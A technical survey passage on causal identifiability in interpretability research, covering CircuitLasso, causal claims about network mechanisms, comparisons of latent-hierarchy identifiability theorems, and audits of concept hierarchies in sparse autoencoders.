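Earlier work offers partial solutions. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes methods that remove variables determined by others or add tests to detect them, but these methods assume that there are no hidden common causes. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues) shows that exact searches which score whole graphs can handle deterministic relations under fairly mild assumptions, but they require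 a lot of computation. In the chain, such a search would reject the graph with $Z$ unconnected, because that graph cannot reproduce the dependence of $Z$ on $X$. However, a graph in which $X$ causes both $Y$ and $Z$ is consistent with the data and has the same number of arrows as the true graph. The two graphs differ on whether changing $Y$ would change $Z$, which is what someone studying a network wants to know.

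Skip connections violate another common assumption. If component $A$ affects $B$ and $B$ affects $C$, then $A$ usually also affects $C$ directly through the residual stream, so the three form a triangle. A model with 12 layers, each with an attention and a feedforward component, has 24 components and up to 2,024 triangles. RLCD's theorem assumes that no triangle contains a latent variable, and the theorem for nonlinear hierarchies assumes that no directed path connects siblings. The theory based on non-Gaussian noise allows arrows between siblings, but it requires independent noise, which a fixed network lacks.

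### CircuitLasso

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) accept that the theorems do not apply and use a method that does not rely on them. The method, CircuitLasso, uses linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the remaining ones become the arrows of the graph. The arrows follow the order in which the network computes its components, so the method does not have to infer their direction from data.

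Yin and colleagues do not rely on identifiability theorems because the residual stream carries information that the model of the circuit leaves out, activations have no independent noise, and the network is not linear. They interpret the error term in the regression as what a linear formula fails to capture, and present the graph as a summary of the strongest dependencies.

InterpBench is a set of small transformers with known circuits. Across 17 tasks, CircuitLasso made an average of 3.2 errors, counting both missing and false arrows. The strongest comparison method, which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients, made 3.0 but took three times as long. CircuitLasso is about as accurate with less computation, but neither method is very accurate. The 16 synthetic circuits have only 3.3 arrows on average, so a graph with no arrows would average 3.3 errors. CircuitLasso averaged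 2.3 on these circuits, missing 1.9 arrows and adding 0.4 false ones.

Yin and colleagues also applied the method to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using sentences from linguistics publications. One arrow runs from a layer-8 feature for eating to a layer-9 feature for hunger or thirst. They call this path anti-causal because people usually feel hungry before they eat. The arrow can still be right if it describes the network's computation, since a mention of food is evidence of hunger whichever came first.

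A second arrow runs from a feature for hunger or thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call it spurious and suggest that the two ideas often occur in the same sentences. This is a problem because the graph is supposed to describe the network, but a pattern in the text has produced the arrow.

### Inputs as noise, and interventions

Although the network computes its features without noise, variation in the inputs can serve as noise. If $Y$ depends on $X$ and on a feature that the graph leaves out, $Y$ is not an exact function of $X$. When the omitted influences on different variables are independent of each other across texts, they behave like independent noise, and faithfulness can hold.

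Omitted features cause errors when several components read them, as the residual stream allows. Suppose features $a$ and $c$ are independent and the graph omits $c$. Let a later feature be $f_1 = a + c$, and a still later one be $f_2 = c$, with no connection from $f_1$ to $f_2$. Since $c = f_1 - a$, a regression finds

$$f_2 = f_1 - a$$

with no error at all. It therefore draws arrows to $f_2$ from both $f_1$ and $a$, and neither arrow exists. A perfect fit gives no protection here.

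A researcher could expose the mistake by intervening on the network: set $f_1$ to another value, run the rest of the network, and see that $f_2$ does not change. Nobody can do this with a respondent's extraversion. Researchers could also add independent random noise to each component to create the variation that the theorems assume, although this might put the network into states that never occur in normal use.

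Unlike a questionnaire, a network has weights, which provide further evidence. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a method that learns activation features and weight components together, and describes each component by the features it reads and writes. This addresses the network's computation more directly than decomposing activations alone.

Both kinds of evidence concern the features the network computes. Intervening on activations shows how the network responds, but it cannot show what caused the text. Altering a single coordinate is easy, but changing one concept and nothing else requires knowing how the network encodes that concept, which is the original identifiability problem.

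### What a causal claim has to assume

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state which kind of claim they are making. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The first level is association, for example when a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request. The second level is intervention. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, this shows an effect on the prompts tested. The third level concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

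Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. An accurate probe does not show that the layer computes refusal, and a successful intervention does not show that the researchers have found the only mechanism or that the effect will extend to new kinds of prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for precisely specified changes. Because the network is deterministic, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with altered activations and attribute any difference in output to the alteration. Claims about changes described in terms of concepts, such as "if the model had judged the request harmful", remain hard to verify.

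Joshi and colleagues also treat identifiability as dependent on how we can interact with a system. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same but respond differently to a nearby magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them, but an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed might.

Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, argue that "validation is not identification", meaning that a test can show that an intervention had an effect without showing why the effect identifies a particular mechanism. For example, replacing a component's activation supports a claim about a circuit only if the circuit includes all the relevant pathways and the replacement does not activate a dormant one. They ask researchers to report whether a claim is causal, name the strategy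 that identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's main audit had a section on identification assumptions, and five treated a validation score as causal support. They chose the papers deliberately, so these figures are not estimates for the whole field. Two coders also found no such section in a second audit of 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so their result provides little evidence about the full texts.

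The same standard applies to the experiments on hidden trees. A regression that finds the code for R at position 2 supports the claim that the activations contain R, but showing that the network uses this code requires an intervention. In the small grammar, a researcher could replace the code for R with the code for P after the network has read "ac", while leaving the tokens unchanged. If later computation relies on the code, the prediction after a third token "c" should change from "a" with certainty to equal chances of "a" and "b", as belief propagation gives for P. If the prediction stays the same, the network may be using the tokens directly, or another copy of R.

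## Pure children, anchors and sparsity compared across the theorems

Every identifiability theorem for latent hierarchies restricts the graph, whether the latent variables are causes of a text or features that a network computes. The theorems differ mainly in how many children each latent variable needs and whether those children may have other parents.

| Theorem | Functions | Variables | Children required | Graphs excluded | What it recovers |
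|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrads (Silva and colleagues) | Linear | Continuous | 3 pure observed children for each latent variable in the output | Observed variables that cause latent ones | Clusters; latent graph up to Markov equivalence |
| Covariance ranks (Huang and colleagues) | Linear | Continuous | $k+1$ pure children and $k+1$ other neighbours for $k$ latent variables | Partly overlapping covers; observed causes | Simplified graph up to Markov equivalence |
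| RLCD (Dong and colleagues) | Linear | Continuous | As above, but fewer if the cover includes observed variables | Triangles with a latent variable; some common effects | Simplified graph up to Markov equivalence |
| GIN (Xie and colleagues) | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Continuous | $2p$ pure children and 1 other neighbour for $p$ latent variables | Observed variables that cause latent ones | Graph, with directions between latent sets |
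| Latent trees (Pearl) | Any probability tables | Binary | 3 neighbours | Anything but a tree | Tree without its root |
| *Bayesian Pyramids* | Probability tables | Discrete, mostly binary | 3 pure children | Arrows that skip a layer | Arrows between adjacent layers |
| Tensor rank (Chen and colleagues) | Full-rank tables | Discrete | 3 pure observed children | Arrows between observed variables | Latent graph up to Markov equivalence |
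| Mixture counts (Kivva and colleagues) | Any non-degenerate | Discrete latent, any observed | No latent variable's children a subset of another's | Arrows between observed variables; higher levels | Each latent variable and their joint distribution |
| Discrete concepts (Kong and colleagues, 2024) | Invertible at the lowest level | Discrete latent, continuous observed | Lowest level: as above. Higher levels: pure children and other neighbours, each with $k+1$ joint states | Triangles; some common effects | Lowest concepts singly; simplified upper graph up to Markov equivalence |
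| Two views (Kong and colleagues, 2023) | Differentiable, jointly invertible | Continuous vectors | 2 pure children | Directed paths between siblings | Directed graph; each vector as a block |
| Selection (Kong and colleagues, 2025) | Smooth, invertible | Continuous concepts with captions | Each part the only one common to some set of wholes | Arrows within a level or across several | Each concept singly |

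Theorems that assume less about the graph often assume more about the functions. For a single latent variable, rank constraints require four neighbours, GIN requires three, and the two-view theorem requires two. But GIN also requires non-Gaussian noise, and the two-view theorem requires observed variables that lose no information.

This order does not hold for pairs of latent variables. A pair with three pure children and three parents satisfies the rank requirement but has too few pure children for GIN, while a pair with four pure children and one parent satisfies GIN but has one neighbour too few for the rank theorem.

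### Latent variables without anchors

An anchor is an observed variable that is a pure child of a single latent variable. The idea is common in topic modelling, where each topic must have a word that occurs in no other topic.

Three latent variables can be identifiable without any anchor. Suppose the observed variable $x_1$ depends on the latent variables $a$ and $b$, $x_2$ on $b$ and $c$, and $x_3$ on $a$ and $c$. Every observed variable has two parents, so none is an anchor. The variables $x_1$ and $x_3$ share only $a$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share only $b$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share only $c$. Each latent variable is therefore the only common parent of its children, as in the example of the cavalry, farm and raid scenes.

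*Beyond the Black Box* requires this pattern at every level, with wholes in place of the observed variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) introduces a similar condition, structural sparsity. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers hidden sources that are independent of one another, so it does not allow a hierarchy above them. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the result to data with more observed variables than sources.

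The theorems for discrete variables instead require that no latent variable's children be a subset of another's. Within one layer, this is equivalent to requiring that each latent variable be the only common parent of some set of its children. If a latent variable $h$ is the only common parent of some of its children, it is also the only common parent of all of them, because adding children to a set can't add common parents. Another latent variable $k$ is a common parent of all of $h$'s children exactly when $h$'s children are a subset of $k$'s.

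Kivva and colleagues recover the connections by counting distinct distributions. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are binary, each observed variable has $2^2 = 4$ distinct distributions, each pair has $2^3 = 8$, and all three together also have 8. The exponents give the number of latent parents, so each variable has two, each pair has three between them, and all three variables have three in total. Any two observed variables must therefore share $2+2-3 = 1$ parent. If all three shared the same parent, there would be four latent variables in total, so each pair must share a different one, and only the original graph fits.

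The next table orders the conditions from strongest to weakest, each implying the one below it. It also shows how many latent variables each condition allows in a hierarchy with six observed variables.

| Condition on each latent variable | Maximum number of latent variables |
|---|---|
| Three pure observed children | 2 |
| One anchor | 6 |
| Children not a subset of another's | 20 |
| Children not identical to another's (no twins) | 63 |

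The maximum of 20 latent variables occurs when each one affects a different set of three observed variables. In practice the gain over anchors may be smaller. The efficient algorithm of Kivva and colleagues requires the columns of the 0/1 matrix of connections to be linearly independent, which again limits the number of latent variables to six. The graph with $a$, $b$ and $c$ meets this requirement.

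The graph conditions are not enough by themselves. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let

$$x_1 = a+b+\varepsilon_1,\quad x_2 = b+c+\varepsilon_2,\quad x_3 = a+c+\varepsilon_3,$$

with Gaussian noise. Every pair of observed variables has covariance 1. A single latent variable with loading 1 on all three gives the same covariances, and larger noise terms can account for the rest of the variance. The same graph is therefore identifiable for suitable discrete variables but not for these linear Gaussian ones.

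### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Whether a condition is necessary also depends on which functions the model allows. Kivva and colleagues let discrete latent variables have any number of states. They call maximality and the absence of twins (latent variables with the same children) necessary because, without these conditions, one can merge or split latent variables without changing the distribution of the observed data. Lee and Gu assume that every latent variable is binary, which rules out merging and splitting and so makes maximality unnecessary. Binary twins are still ambiguous if the probability tables are unrestricted, because one can relabel their joint states without changing that distribution. In linear non-Gaussian models, twins are distinguishable if their effects on the observed variables are not proportional.

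The subset condition is necessary in the same sense. If every child of $h$ is also a child of $k$, one can swap the labels of $h$ for only some values of $k$, as in the example of nose and eye shapes. The swap leaves the data unchanged but can make $h$ and $k$ independent when they were dependent before. With unrestricted tables, one therefore cannot tell from the data whether $h$ and $k$ are related.

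The numbers of children required by the theorems for linear hierarchies are sufficient but not necessary. The rank-based search can succeed on a graph in which one latent variable has three neighbours instead of four, and non-Gaussian data can in principle identify a latent variable with only two children. The two-view and selection theorems also state sufficient conditions.

Non-degeneracy is harder to classify. It requires, among other things, that every combination of latent states have positive probability. Kivva and colleagues state that the latent variables cannot be identified without non-degeneracy, and Kong and colleagues include it among their necessary conditions. But Gu and Xu (2019), in *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models*, prove identifiability for models that exclude some combinations, by restricting how the observed variables respond to the latent ones.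 When it is known which latent variables each observed variable depends on, their conditions for recovering the excluded combinations and the probabilities are necessary and sufficient.

### Concepts that imply other concepts

Ordinary concepts seem to violate several of these conditions. The mismatches described here are inferences from the stated conditions, not published results about neural networks.

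In an "is a" hierarchy, a specific concept implies a general one. Every poodle is a dog, so the combination "poodle but not dog" has probability zero, which violates non-degeneracy. The counting method also fails, because it requires two binary variables to have four joint states, and "dog" and "poodle" have only three. Since 3 is prime, the method would report a single three-state variable.

One solution is to accept that result and use one variable with the states "no dog", "other dog" and "poodle". All three states have positive probability, but the general concept "dog" is now two of those states rather than a separate cause. Another solution is to use attributes such as coat and ear shape instead of categories. A breed can make a curly coat likely without making any combination impossible. This gives a hierarchy of influences rather than an "is a" hierarchy.

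Gu and Xu's model keeps both binary variables. It comes from educational testing, where one skill may be a prerequisite for another. Treating "dog" as a prerequisite for "poodle" rules out only the impossible combination, a poodle that is not a dog. In the model's main version, students who have every skill a question requires have one probability of answering it correctly, and all other students have a lower one.

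The model fits other aspects of concepts less well. It always gives positive probability to the state in which every attribute is present, so "poodle" and "terrier" cannot be mutually exclusive. We also cannot tell from the data whether an observed variable requires only "poodle" or both "dog" and "poodle", because the same cases satisfy both requirements. The prerequisite arrows show which combinations are allowed, not what causes what.

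### Several parents and skipped levels

Concepts often belong to more than one general category. Suppose an animal's class (mammal or bird) and its habitat (sea or land) both affect every observed variable. Then neither has a pure child, and the two are twins. Rank constraints could recover them as a pair if they had enough neighbours. If diet is a third latent variable and each observed variable depends on a different two of the three, the graph matches the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$. The subset condition then holds without any anchors.

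Links that skip a level create triangles. If a dog's breed affects its head, its head affects its ears, and its breed also affects its ears directly, all three variables are adjacent to each other. RLCD and the 2024 discrete theorem exclude triangles that contain a latent variable. Merging head and ears into one vector removes the triangle but hides the arrow between them. Adding a copy of the breed variable at the level of the head also removes the triangle, because the direct effect then passes through the copy. But the copy always equals the original, so states in which the two differ have probability zero, and non-degeneracy fails again.

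### Absorption in SAE features

Sparse autoencoder features provide some evidence about how learned concepts relate, but feature absorption complicates this evidence. Absorption occurs when a specific child feature suppresses a more general parent feature. For example, a feature for female names may stop activating on "Lily" once the dictionary has a separate feature for that name, because activating one feature satisfies the sparsity constraint better than activating two.

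Impossible states remain a problem under absorption. If a child always implies its parent, the state "child on, parent off" never occurs, and if absorption is complete, "both on" never occurs. Non-degeneracy fails in both cases. The three-state coding still works in both, since "poodle" can mean that the poodle feature is on, whether or not the dog feature is on.

This coding may be hard to extend to large groups. With 13 mutually exclusive children, a merged variable needs 15 states, and a table of four such variables has more than 50,000 cells. If the children can occur together, the merged variable needs many more states.

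### An audit of vision models

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 features, on activations from three vision encoders. For most types, they drew an arrow from parent to child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, with each case weighted by the child's activation strength.

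The table covers SAEs trained on CLIP, an encoder that learns from images and captions. Matryoshka SAEs learn to reconstruct the input at several nested dictionary sizes or sparsity levels, EWG-SAE puts features in fixed groups, and H-SAE has a built-in two-level tree. The last column is the number of arrows divided by the number of features with at least one parent, calculated from the published counts.

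| SAE | Features in the graph | Features at level 3 or deeper | Average parents per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 2.1 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | 1.0 |

Many features have several parents, except in H-SAE, where the design allows only one. This suggests that pure children cannot be assumed, although the arrows represent co-activation, not causation. The graphs provide no evidence about triangles because the researchers deleted every direct arrow that duplicated a longer path, which removes all triangles from an acyclic graph.

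The audit's implication score is the share of inputs activating a child that also activate its parent. The 90% threshold keeps this score high by design. The sixth type, MP-SAE, selects features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones did not, and the threshold left its graph on CLIP empty. When Grandien and colleagues drew its arrows with a different similarity measure, the implication score was only 0.12. But in 97% of the resulting parent-child pairs, the supposed parent was no more general than the child, so many of the low scores may come from wrongly chosen pairs rather than absorption.

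The researchers also identified a "soft" form of absorption, in which both features are active but the parent is weaker when the child is stronger. They measured it by the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child. The average correlation was 0.34 in the MP-SAE graph and positive for every type of SAE, but each type also had many parents with negative correlations. Matryoshka SAEs reduced complete suppression but not the soft form. In H-SAE, parents and children were active together by design, but their strengths were still poorly correlated and the children often had no clear meaning.

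Some recovered groups made sense, such as a chicken feature with roosters, hens and eggs below it. Another feature grouped swimming pools with billiards tables, probably because the captions CLIP was trained on use "pool" for both. This hierarchy reflects the encoder's training data more than any relation between the objects.

### Tree SAE

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that co-activation alone can produce false parent–child pairs. One feature in the paper's language-model SAE was active on 20% of tokens and had no interpretable meaning, yet appeared to be the parent of most of the interpretable features. A feature for times and days also appeared to be the parent of one for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on the same tokens.

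They therefore add a second test. It uses a linear classifier to find the direction $d^*$ in activation space that best detects the child's activity. With $d_p$ and $d_c$ as the vectors that the parent and child add to the reconstruction, the score is

$$\min(d^{*\top}d_c,\; d^{*\top}d_p).$$

A high score means both features help represent the child's concept. The political feature fails this test because the time feature contributes little to its direction.

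Tree SAE assigns each child feature to one parent and lets it activate only when the parent does. Its training objective also requires the upper levels to reconstruct the input without the lower ones. On GPT-2 small, it performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on a test of absorption, and both did better than a standard SAE. Although MP-SAE had recovered a known hierarchy from artificial data in earlier work, it did worse than the standard SAE. Tree SAE also found more pairs that passed both tests, but this is partly because its objective encourages parents to help represent their children's concepts.

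The tree cannot show whether concepts inside the network have pure children, because the architecture gives every feature at most one parent. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues interpret as diversity. If siblings exclude one another, they are dependent given their parent, whereas latent tree models usually assume they are independent given their parent. But rare features seldom coincide even when they are independent, so the low rate does not show whether siblings exclude one another.

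The activation rule also makes "child on, parent off" impossible, which violates non-degeneracy. Cao and colleagues suggest a softer rule to reduce the number of features that never activate. The softer rule could give this state a positive probability, but the exceptions would come from the SAE's design and would not mean that the network represents poodles that are not dogs.
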